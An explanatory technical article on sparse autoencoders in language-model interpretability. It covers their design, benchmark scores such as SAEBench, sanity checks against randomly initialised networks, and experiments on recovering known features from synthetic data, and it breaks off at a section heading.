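# Testing sparse autoencoders against known features and random networks

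## Sparse autoencoders and the scores used to judge them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each sample of that activity as a combination of a few parts chosen from many thousands, and researchers then try to identify what each part stands for, such as legal terms or apostrophes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) was one of the early demonstrations on language models, and within a year teams at OpenAI and Anthropic had scaled the method up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

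Researchers use a few standard scores to choose between the many versions of the sparse autoencoder. The scores are indirect because nobody has a list of the properties that a language model represents, so a high score may not mean that an autoencoder has found them. Some researchers test the scores on artificial data or on game-playing networks, where they know which properties an autoencoder should find. Others use networks with random weights, or autoencoders with random parts, to see how good the scores can be when training has contributed little or nothing.

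### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations, and the list for one token at one layer is an activation vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The residual stream is the vector that passes from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to it. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many of the experiments, this vector has 2,304 entries.

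The simplest way to interpret such a vector is one entry, or neuron, at a time, but this rarely works in language models. It sometimes works in networks that classify images, where certain neurons respond only to curves at a particular angle. Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. When Cunningham and colleagues looked for the entry of the residual stream that best represented apostrophes, they found one that represented different things at different strengths.

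A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, developed and demonstrated in very small networks. On this view a network represents features, properties of the input such as "this text is in French", as directions in activation space, and it has more features than dimensions. An activation vector x is then a weighted sum of feature directions f:

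x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here m is much larger than the number of dimensions, and on any one input almost all of the weights a are zero. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference stays low if features are rarely active, since two overlapping features are then seldom active at the same time.

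Elhage and colleagues showed the effect with five artificial features and a two-dimensional space. When the features were active on most inputs, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

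Elhage and colleagues stressed that it is uncertain how far this carries over to large networks. Polysemantic neurons do not settle the question, because they also arise when features at right angles to each other are rotated away from the neuron axes, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. There is also no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, which they found too broad, and counting only properties that people can understand, which they found too narrow. They used a third definition, which they called slightly circular, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to.

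### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activation vectors are sparse sums of feature directions, one can try to recover those directions from a large collection of vectors. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder is one approach to it and has the following parts.

The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix of weights and adds a bias, which gives one number for each latent. A latent is a hidden unit of the autoencoder, and there are more of them than there are dimensions in x: an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with 32 latents per dimension has 73,728. An activation rule σ then sets most of these numbers to zero:

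z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The latents that remain above zero are active, or "fire", on that input. The decoder turns them back into an activation vector. Each latent has its own decoder direction d, one column of the matrix W_dec, and the decoder adds these directions up in proportion to the latents' values:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The full set of decoder directions is the autoencoder's dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small, while the language model itself stays fixed. In the basic design the loss for one input is

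‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values, weighted by the constant λ. This penalty pushes latents towards zero and so favours reconstructions that use few of them. Designers usually keep the decoder directions at length one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the latents' values smaller.

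In a small example with two dimensions and three latents, the decoder directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the encoder uses the same directions, and all biases are zero. For the activation vector x = (3, 4), the encoder computes 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the activation rule keeps only the largest of these, z is (0, 0, 5) and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so one latent reproduces the input exactly. If the rule kept every positive number, all three latents would fire and the decoder would return (6, 8), a squared error of 25, because the overlapping directions count the same content twice. Training with that rule would have to find other weights and biases to reconstruct x accurately.

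Another exact answer is z = (3, 4, 0), since 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) is also (3, 4). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5 for the first answer and 0.7 for the second, so the first has the lower loss. But the loss does not depend on how the network produced x. If the network had activated two features together, along d₁ and d₂, the autoencoder would report one feature that was absent and miss the two that were present, even though it reconstructed x perfectly and used fewer active features than the network did.

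The main variants differ in how they enforce or arrange sparsity:

- A ReLU autoencoder sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest to the penalty in the loss.
- TopK keeps the k largest numbers for each input and zeroes the others.
- BatchTopK makes the same cut across a whole batch of inputs, so that one input can have more active latents than another as long as the average is k.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold; a number below it becomes zero and a number above it passes through unchanged.
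- Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the nested dolls, must reconstruct the input from a small first group of latents alone, then from a larger group that contains it, and so on, which draws the broadest features into the first group.

A latent's encoder weights determine when it fires, and its decoder weights determine what it adds to the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for both, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should also define it. Most later designs train the two sets of weights separately, so they can come to differ. One of the latents that Cunningham and colleagues examined fired almost only on apostrophes. Removing its contribution from the residual stream mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s", as in "let's". Evidence about when a latent fires is separate from evidence about how its direction affects the model, and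 finding one does not guarantee the other.

### The standard scores

Most comparisons of sparse autoencoders now use SAEBench, a public test suite from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), who trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs and measured them in eight ways. Chanin (2026) calls it the de facto standard in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

Explained variance measures reconstruction. It is one minus the average squared error of the reconstruction, divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their own mean:

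1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the mean. The score depends on both the encoder and the decoder. It is not very informative by itself, because reconstruction is easy for an autoencoder that can use as many latents as it likes. Principal component analysis, a classical method that rotates the axes, reconstructs perfectly in SAEBench but has nearly every component active on every input. Researchers therefore report explained variance alongside L0, the average number of latents active on one input, which depends only on the encoder. L0 is typically between 20 and 200. Even together, the two scores can be misleading. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could in theory give every activation vector its own latent, and so have an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction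 but explain nothing.

Loss recovered asks whether the reconstruction preserves what the language model needs. The experimenter replaces x with x̂ while the model runs and measures the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. With H* for this loss, H_orig for the loss of the untouched model and H₀ for the loss when zeros replace x, the score is

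(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

If the original model has a loss of 3, replacing the activations with zeros raises it to 11, and replacing them with the reconstruction raises it to 3.4, then the score is (11 − 3.4) / (11 − 3) = 0.95. This score also depends on both the encoder and the decoder.

An auto-interpretability score measures how well words can describe a latent. One language model is given passages on which the latent fires and writes a short explanation. A model given only that explanation then predicts where the latent fires on other text. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for single neurons, the model predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true values. Cunningham and colleagues obtained 0.55 for a latent with the explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with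 'w'", and 0.19 for one that supposedly marked legal terms. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed yes-or-no versions that require less compute. In detection, the model judges whether a whole passage makes the latent fire. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens highlighted and judges whether the highlights are in the right places. An explanation that names the right tokens but misses the context they must occur in can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

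SAEBench uses a form of detection. For each of 1,000 latents, it gives the judge fourteen passages, four that activate the latent and ten chosen at random, and the score is the judge's accuracy. A judge that always answered "no" would score about 0.71, provided that none of the random passages happened to activate the latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages, so the same judge would score 0.5 there, and scores from different papers are therefore not on the same scale.

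Simulation, detection and fuzzing all compare a description with the latent's pattern of firing, so they depend directly only on the encoder. The decoder can affect them only by shaping the encoder's weights during training. Paulo and colleagues give an example of an effect that these scores don't measure. When active, a latent in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words to do with reputation, but no simple description covered the text on which the latent fired, and its detection score was 0.6. They proposed another score that does involve the decoder, based on the text a model generates while an experimenter alters the latent. However, the auto-interpretability scores in common use are based on firing.

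Sparse probing starts from a concept that people have already labelled, such as the profession of the person in a short biography. The experimenter picks the k latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples, trains a simple classifier on them and measures its accuracy on new examples. SAEBench draws 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, including tasks on the language of a document and the sentiment of a product review. Its main setting is k = 1, so the classifier uses a single latent. A later version of the test in the suite uses 113 datasets. Karvonen and colleagues also ran the procedure on single raw entries of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream and got an accuracy of 0.65, which all of their autoencoders clearly beat. Like auto-interpretability, sparse probing uses only the values of the latents, so replacing the decoder with random numbers after training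 would not change the result.

Causal editing puts a changed activation vector back into the model. The usual benchmark is RAVEL, by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), which tests whether an edit can change one fact about a thing without changing the others. In the standard example, the aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan. The experimenter runs the model on a sentence about Paris and another about Tokyo, encodes the activation vector at each city's name, and replaces the Paris values with the Tokyo values on a chosen set of latents. The decoder turns the result back into an activation vector, which replaces the original while the model completes the sentence about Paris. If the chosen latents capture the country and nothing else, the model now completes "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan", but still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

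The cause score is the share of edits that change the target attribute as intended, and the isolation score is the share of cases in which other attributes stay the same. The final causal editing score is the average of the two. An edit that did nothing would get 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, so a final score near 0.5 is possible without any successful edits. Huang and colleagues used a linear classifier to choose the latents, whereas SAEBench trains a mask that includes each latent in the swap or leaves it out. The mask is trained on 7,000 examples. In half of them the edit should change the target attribute, and in the other half it should leave a different attribute unchanged. A supervised method that can also learn its own directions reaches 0.87 in SAEBench, which serves as a rough upper reference point for the autoencoders. The score depends on both the encoder, which supplies the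 values to swap, and the decoder, which determines how the swap affects the model. Reconstruction error also affects the score, because whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce is lost in the edit.

The four other measures in SAEBench also involve the decoder. One detects feature absorption, in which a latent for a general property fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent activates instead. The other three change or delete latents and test, respectively, whether this removes dangerous biological knowledge, removes a classifier's bias, or disrupts one category without affecting neighbouring ones.

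These measures rank autoencoders differently. In the usual range of L0, Matryoshka autoencoders did worse than TopK and BatchTopK on loss recovered, but best on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that the balance of sparsity and reconstruction, which most designers had tried to improve, is necessary but not sufficient. When scores conflict, the natural way to decide which to trust is to judge them against the aim of training the autoencoder. Cunningham and colleagues stated that aim precisely: for every feature direction in the network, the dictionary should contain a direction close to it.

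None of the standard scores measures that. Explained variance and loss recovered measure how well the autoencoder preserves the network's activations and predictions as a whole, and many different dictionaries could do that. Auto-interpretability checks an explanation of a latent against the same latent, and, as Shi and colleagues observe, the network need not use a feature that words describe well. Sparse probing and RAVEL use outside labels, but people chose them, and the network may use different categories. RAVEL comes closest because it requires a change in the model's behavior. But its mask may combine many latents, so a good result does not identify any one of them as the feature for "country".

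A direct comparison requires features known independently of the autoencoder. With synthetic data, an experimenter can compute the mean max cosine similarity, which measures how closely the dictionary matches the true directions, and with a chess or Othello model, they can check latents against the board position. There is no list of a language model's true features to check against.

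## What a test with a known answer or a random network can show

Researchers can test a score in two ways without a list of a language model's features. In a known-answer test, they train autoencoders where they already know the true features, and check whether the score is high for autoencoders that found them and low for autoencoders that missed them. They need to include the autoencoders that missed them because a score that gave every autoencoder 0.9 would also be high for the successful ones. In a null-model test, they compute the score where there is nothing learned to find, such as for an autoencoder trained on a network with random weights, and check whether the score falls.

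A known-answer test compares the score directly with the truth, but it requires synthetic data or a specialised network, and a score that works there may not work on a language model. A null-model test can use a real language model's architecture and ordinary text, but it detects only scores that stay high when the network has learned nothing. A score can still pass by falling for an irrelevant reason. For example, if random weights made the activations smaller, a score that measured only their size would fall too.

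### Earlier tests on saliency maps and probes

The null-model test comes from work on saliency maps, which mark the pixels most relevant to a classifier's decision. Researchers often judged these maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared a trained network's map with the map for the same network after replacing its weights with random numbers. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change a great deal. They randomized the layers one after another, starting nearest the output, and measured how similar the maps remained to the original.

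The simplest method, the gradient, passed the test. It measures how much a small change to each pixel would alter the class score. Its maps changed substantially, as did the maps from GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, was minimally sensitive to the weights. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained network.

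With integrated gradients, a method that multiplies an averaged gradient by the input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The maps from before and after randomization stayed correlated if the signs of their values were ignored, but with signs included, the correlation dropped to zero almost immediately. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on how the experimenter compares the maps.

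In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network had to memorize the labels and did no better than guessing on new images. A map that explains the relation between images and labels should differ between this network and one trained on the correct labels.

Experiments with autoencoders test the scores, whereas these experiments tested the saliency maps themselves. An autoencoder trained on a random network will have different latents from one trained on a language model, and the experiments check whether its score also differs.

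A similar idea comes from research on probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy may mean that the activations encode the property, or only that the probe is powerful enough to learn the task by itself. To tell these apart in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorizing each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

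A linear probe on activations from ELMo, an early language model, identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and reached 71.2% on the control task, which used random tags. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer was slightly more accurate on parts of speech, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

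However, each random tag depends on the word, and the activations carry information about which word they came from, so performance on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise.

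### Three senses of "real feature"

To interpret either kind of test, one has to say what the score is supposed to detect. A feature can be real in at least three senses:

- It can be a regularity in the input data, such as a tendency for certain texts to end in a certain way.
- It can be a variable encoded in the activations, so that someone with access to the activation vector could work out its value.
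- It can be a variable that the network uses, so that changing it inside the network changes the output accordingly.

A latent can track a regularity in the data without encoding the variable a researcher has in mind. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT-3.5. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, meaning that it ranked a random AI text above a random human one 82% of the time. But the latent fired mainly on periods and other punctuation, and in this dataset AI texts more often ended in a period and human texts in a space. The latent encoded punctuation rather than authorship, though the model could still encode authorship elsewhere.

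Latents can also encode a variable that has little effect on the network's output. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* studies a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings implied by option prices. A linear model could estimate the price of the underlying fund from the autoencoder's latents, so the latents encoded that price. The experimenters then altered individual latents and measured how far the forecast moved. Altering latents associated with the fund's price moved the forecast no more than altering randomly chosen latents did. Altering latents associated with the gap between an option's strike price and the fund's current price moved the forecast 4.49 times as much as their random baseline.

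The network might still use the fund's price through several latents at once. In the same experiment, past skew (a measure of how implied volatility varies across strike prices) did not stand out from the random baseline on its own, but it had a detectable effect in combination with the strike-price gap. So a null result from changing one latent at a time is weaker evidence than a positive result.

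Auto-interpretability tests whether a latent follows a regularity that words can describe, sparse probing tests whether a property is encoded, and RAVEL tests whether the network uses it. None of these standard scores directly measures whether the network acquired the feature through training. A network with random weights can also encode properties of its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy from the activations of a randomly initialized network. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-imaging analysis, without a correction for multiple comparisons, found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

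### How a random network counts as evidence

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the null-model test to autoencoders. The argument behind it has three premises:

1. Researchers offer a high score as evidence that an autoencoder has found features that the network learned.
2. The score is about as high when the network has learned nothing.
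3. A result that is about as likely whether or not a claim is true gives little reason to believe the claim.

So the score alone is weak evidence of learned features. The second premise is empirical, and Heap and colleagues report that it holds for auto-interpretability scores in many of their settings, though not all. The conclusion does not imply that autoencoders find nothing learned in trained networks, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim this.

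Bayes' rule makes the third premise precise. For a latent with a high score, it gives

odds after seeing the score = odds before × P(high score | learned) / P(high score | not learned)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. "Learned" here means that the latent tracks a feature the network acquired in training. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however high the score is.

Suppose an autoencoder has 1,000 latents, of which 200 track learned features and 800 do not. If 90% of the first group and 60% of the second have high scores, that is 180 and 480 latents, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. A high score then raises the probability that a latent tracks a learned feature from 20% to only 27% (180 of 660). If only 9% of the second group, or 72 latents, had high scores, the ratio would be 10 and the probability would rise to 71%, even though the share of the first group with high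 scores would be unchanged.

A randomized network provides an estimate of that second rate, because none of its latents can track a learned feature. The estimate is imperfect, since latents that track nothing learned may score differently in a trained network than in a random one. A known-answer test can provide both rates, because the experimenter can sort the latents by whether they match a ground-truth feature. However, those rates apply to a different network or to artificial data.

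The estimate also depends on the choice of null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several besides a fully random network, including networks with only one block of layers randomized and networks taken from partway through training. If a score is as high halfway through training as at the end, it can't be good evidence of anything the network learned in the second half. Frozen baselines keep the trained network but fix part of the autoencoder at or near random values. They test whether the autoencoder's training contributed to the score.

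### Structure in random networks

One objection to the null-model argument is that a random network still carries structure from its input. Suppose that the input x to a layer is a sparse sum of feature directions f with weights a, as in the superposition hypothesis, and that the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. The output is

Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + … + aₘ(Wfₘ)

Multiplying by the matrix changes the directions but leaves the sparse weights a unchanged. An autoencoder could therefore find the same features in the output as in the input. This derivation covers only multiplication by a matrix, and real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In a small artificial example, Heap and colleagues found that the sparse structure remained after passing through a random network with such steps, and even seemed to become sharper. They accept that an autoencoder trained on a random network might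 accurately represent that network's simple computation.

The objection is correct, but it only limits the argument. If a researcher claims only that the latents track regularities in text, a random network is a poor null model, because its activations still encode some of those regularities. A better null model would destroy the structure of the input. Heap and colleagues included such a control, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared so that no word had a consistent representation. But if the claim is that the latents show what the network learned, a random network is still a suitable comparison, because any structure it has must come from the input or the architecture.

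A similar dispute followed the tests on saliency maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that in a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. The maps for a trained network and a random one might therefore be similar even if the method depended on the weights. They designed tasks in which training should make a difference. In one, each input showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct label. Because they had built the task, they knew which photograph the map should highlight.

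Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. It therefore passed this test, as did the ordinary gradient, even though Guided Backpropagation had failed the original test. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the choice of images may have partly caused the original failure. They still agreed that an explanation of a network should depend on the network, but doubted that passing such a test was enough to choose between methods. For autoencoders, their result suggests comparing trained and random networks on latents where training should matter, such as those that respond to context, since latents that respond to one particular word may be easy to explain in either network.

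### Averages and individual latents

Another objection is that two autoencoders can have the same average score but very different latents. Suppose the average is 0.8 for both a trained and a random network, but 10% of latents in the trained network score above 0.95, compared with 1% in the random one. A score that high would be ten times as common in the trained network, so researchers might learn something about an individual latent from it. A null-model test should therefore compare the whole distribution of scores. If the distributions are also the same, no cut-off will distinguish the two networks, and researchers need to measure something else.

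Heap and colleagues did find differences that the average score missed. They calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is low if the latent fires on a single token and high if it fires on many different ones. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, whereas latents from the randomized networks tended to remain specific to one or a few tokens. This is some evidence that autoencoders find more complex features in trained networks, but it doesn't make the average score more reliable. High entropy alone also doesn't show that a feature is complex, because entropy was consistently high in the control with random token vectors, where a latent had no stable word to respond to.

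### Practical usefulness

Whether an autoencoder is useful and whether its latents are real features are separate questions. An edge detector is useful for processing images even though it explains nothing about a classifier, and a dictionary of true features might not help if a simpler method could extract the same information from the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues added probes built on autoencoder latents to a set of five standard methods and found no consistent improvement across 113 classification datasets, even when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. They noted that even a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage on such tasks, so the result is evidence about the practical value of current autoencoders but doesn't establish how many true features those autoencoders find.

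## Recovering known features from synthetic data

The most direct test against known features uses artificial activation vectors. An experimenter chooses a set of feature directions, makes each vector by adding a few of them together, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the vectors alone. The experimenter can then compare the autoencoder's decoder directions with the true ones.

### Trained toy networks and constructed data

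One source of such vectors is a small trained network like the one Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition. Its input is a list with one number per feature. A matrix compresses this list into fewer dimensions, and the network learns to restore the list from the compressed vector. Each column of the matrix is one feature's direction, so the experimenter can read the ground truth from the weights. But the network may not represent every feature. In the example with five features and two dimensions, it represented only two features when features were active on most inputs, so no autoencoder could recover the other three from the compressed vectors.

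The alternative is to construct the vectors directly, usually from random directions. Every feature is then present, and the experimenter controls how many there are, how often each is active and how strongly. But the data contain only the structure the experimenter thought to include. A trained network may arrange its directions according to which features matter most or occur together, and random directions don't reflect this. The difference matters less in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where random directions are nearly at right angles to each other anyway.

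### The first recovery experiment

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge used constructed data in 2022, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Conjecture is an AI safety company). They drew 512 directions at random in a space of 256 dimensions and generated each activation vector as follows:

1. They drew 512 correlated random numbers, one per feature, and converted each to a value between 0 and 1. These values served as provisional probabilities, and correlated features tended to have high probabilities on the same inputs.
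2. They reduced the probabilities exponentially along the list of features, so that features near the end were much rarer than those near the beginning.
3. They rescaled the probabilities so that five features were active on average.
4. They chose the active features at random with these probabilities, gave each a strength between 0 and 1, and added up their directions in proportion to their strengths.

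The ReLU autoencoder had 512 latents and a penalty on their average value. It recovered almost all of the true directions, but only when the penalty's coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a smaller coefficient, it could reconstruct the vectors accurately but recover the features poorly, as the Conjecture team had thought it might. With a larger one, too few latents fired.

A single latent is enough to show why the penalty has an upper limit. Suppose its decoder direction is exactly right and the feature has strength a on some input. The latent's value z then contributes (a − z)² + λz to the loss, which is smallest at

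z = a − λ/2

or at zero if a is less than λ/2. With a = 2 and λ = 1, the best value is 1.5. The penalty therefore makes every latent understate its feature, and features weaker than λ/2 disappear altogether. If λ is close to zero, on the other hand, the loss hardly distinguishes a reconstruction that uses five latents from one that uses fifty, so training has little reason to find the sparse one.

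The size of the dictionary mattered less. Autoencoders with between one and eight times as many latents as there were features recovered nearly all of the directions, although larger dictionaries needed larger penalty coefficients. This was at least partly because the penalty used an average over latents instead of a sum, so doubling the number of latents halved the penalty's weight on each one unless the coefficient doubled too.

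Other researchers have replicated the result on constructed data and published their code. The original team also trained autoencoders on a language model with 31 million parameters. The results differed enough from those on the constructed data that the team called for further experiments to explain why.

### Mean max cosine similarity

To measure recovery, the Conjecture team introduced the mean max cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For m ground-truth features f and decoder directions d, the score is

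(1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dⱼ, fᵢ)

The score is the cosine similarity between each feature and its closest decoder direction, averaged over the features. It does not depend on the order of the latents or the length of the decoder directions, and the dictionary can be larger or smaller than the set of features.

The score can overstate recovery in two ways. First, several features can share the same closest latent. If a single latent points halfway between two perpendicular features, each has a cosine of 0.71 with it, so the score is 0.71 even though the autoencoder has found neither. Second, surplus latents never lower the score, because adding a direction cannot reduce a feature's maximum cosine. A dictionary that contained all 512 true directions and 100,000 meaningless ones would score 1. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, avoids the first problem by pairing latents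 and features one to one, and separately reports how many latents track a feature that no other latent tracks.

An average best cosine of 0.5 could mean that the autoencoder found half of the features exactly and missed the rest, or that it roughly approximated all of them. Some researchers therefore count the share of features whose best cosine exceeds a threshold. Both measures use only the decoder, so neither tests whether a latent fires when its feature is active.

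Even a random dictionary scores above zero, because one of its thousands of directions will be fairly close to any given feature. To estimate how close, we can choose the axes so that the feature lies along the first one. Its cosine with a random unit vector is then that vector's first coordinate, which has a mean of zero by symmetry. The squares of the vector's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√n. In high dimensions, the cosine's distribution is close to normal.

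In 100 dimensions, the cosine similarity between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 3,200 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a dictionary of 3,200 random directions has a mean max cosine similarity of roughly 0.35. For the Conjecture setup, with 512 directions in 256 dimensions, the chance level is about 0.19. For an autoencoder with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the largest draw is about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, but the standard deviation is only 0.021, so the chance level is about 0.09. A score of 0.35 would therefore be no better than chance for the 100-dimensional dictionary but far above chance for the Gemma autoencoder.

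Chance matters much less when the threshold is high. Korznikov and colleagues use the standard upper bound e^(−nt²/2) on the probability that a random direction in n dimensions has a cosine of at least t with a given feature. For t = 0.8 and n = 100, the bound is e^(−32), so even with 3,200 random directions, the probability that any of them comes that close is at most about 4 in 100 billion. In 2,304 dimensions, the probability is negligible.

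### A test with 3,200 features

Earlier experiments on synthetic data typically had about twice as many latents as dimensions, whereas autoencoders for language models often have 32 times as many or more. Korznikov and colleagues designed a test with the larger ratio. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated activation vectors as

x = Σᵢ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

where bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength, drawn from a log-normal distribution centred near 1. Features were active independently of one another, with 20 active on average.

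In one version of the data, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, the frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 6.3% down to about 0.0003%, so the most common feature was about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Real autoencoders have a similarly long tail of rarely active latents. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both the same as in the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine with the closest decoder direction was above 0.8, meaning an angle of less than 37 degrees.

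| Architecture | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 297 of 3,200 (9%) |
| JumpReLU | 3 of 3,200 | 225 of 3,200 (7%) |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU had an explained variance of about 0.67 when features were equally frequent and 0.71 when they were not, compared with 0.8 or more for autoencoders trained on real activations. Although they reconstructed about two-thirds of the variance, each found only three of the 3,200 true features. TopK, whose activation rule differs only slightly from BatchTopK's, found nearly all of them.

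The paper's main claim narrowed during revision. The abstract of a February 2026 preprint stated that sparse autoencoders recover only 9% of true features and so "fail at their core task", and the TopK result was in an appendix. The abstract of the version accepted at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, limits the finding to three of the four architectures, which recover 7–9%. Korznikov and colleagues now conclude that a good reconstruction score does not guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has recovered the true features.

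The narrower claim fits the results better. When all features were equally frequent, explained variance clearly failed to reveal that BatchTopK and JumpReLU had recovered almost none of them. The 9% result with unequal frequencies is less striking than it looks, because it weights every feature equally, however rare. The most common feature is about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Features at least a tenth as frequent as the most common one make up only 23% of all features but account for about 90% of all activations.

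Korznikov and colleagues found that the recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. If they were exactly the most frequent, the 9% of features that BatchTopK recovered would account for about 59% of activations, and an explained variance of 0.71 would be unsurprising. The 43% that TopK recovered would account for nearly 99%. The rarest features were active about once in 300,000 inputs, so the training sample would have to be very large to include more than a few examples of each.

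### Near the limit of sparse recovery

Whether the failures reveal a general weakness depends partly on how hard the task was. Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, gives a rule of thumb. If k of m possible features are active and the feature directions are known, one can work out which are active from roughly

k × ln(m/k)

dimensions. With 20 of 3,200 features active, this is 20 × ln(160), or about 101, and the data had 100. The rule leaves out a constant that depends on the method and the accuracy required, so it does not establish that the task was just possible or just impossible. But it does put the setup near the limit. The first experiment was much easier by this measure, as 5 of 512 features need only about 23 dimensions and it had 256.

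The same rule suggests that real autoencoders may face an easier problem. If Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features with 160 active at a time, representing them would take about 980 dimensions, less than half of the 2,304 available. Nobody knows the true numbers, and a language model could have many more features than its autoencoders have latents. Korznikov and colleagues matched the ratio of latents to dimensions, but that alone does not match the difficulty. They argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. Correlations between features might make it harder, but a larger space with the same ratio could make it easier.

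The rule of thumb also assumes a good method for working out which features are active. According to Shi and colleagues, sparse optimization, which searches for the sparsest combination of features that fits the vector, can succeed with a number of dimensions proportional to k, the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor. A single linear map that has to recover every combination of k active features needs a number nearly proportional to k². For 20 active features, that suggests roughly 400 dimensions instead of 100. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is much closer to the linear map, because it is one linear map followed by a cut-off and cannot search for the sparsest combination. However, it can tolerate occasional mistakes, which relaxes the requirement.

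### What the true dictionary would score

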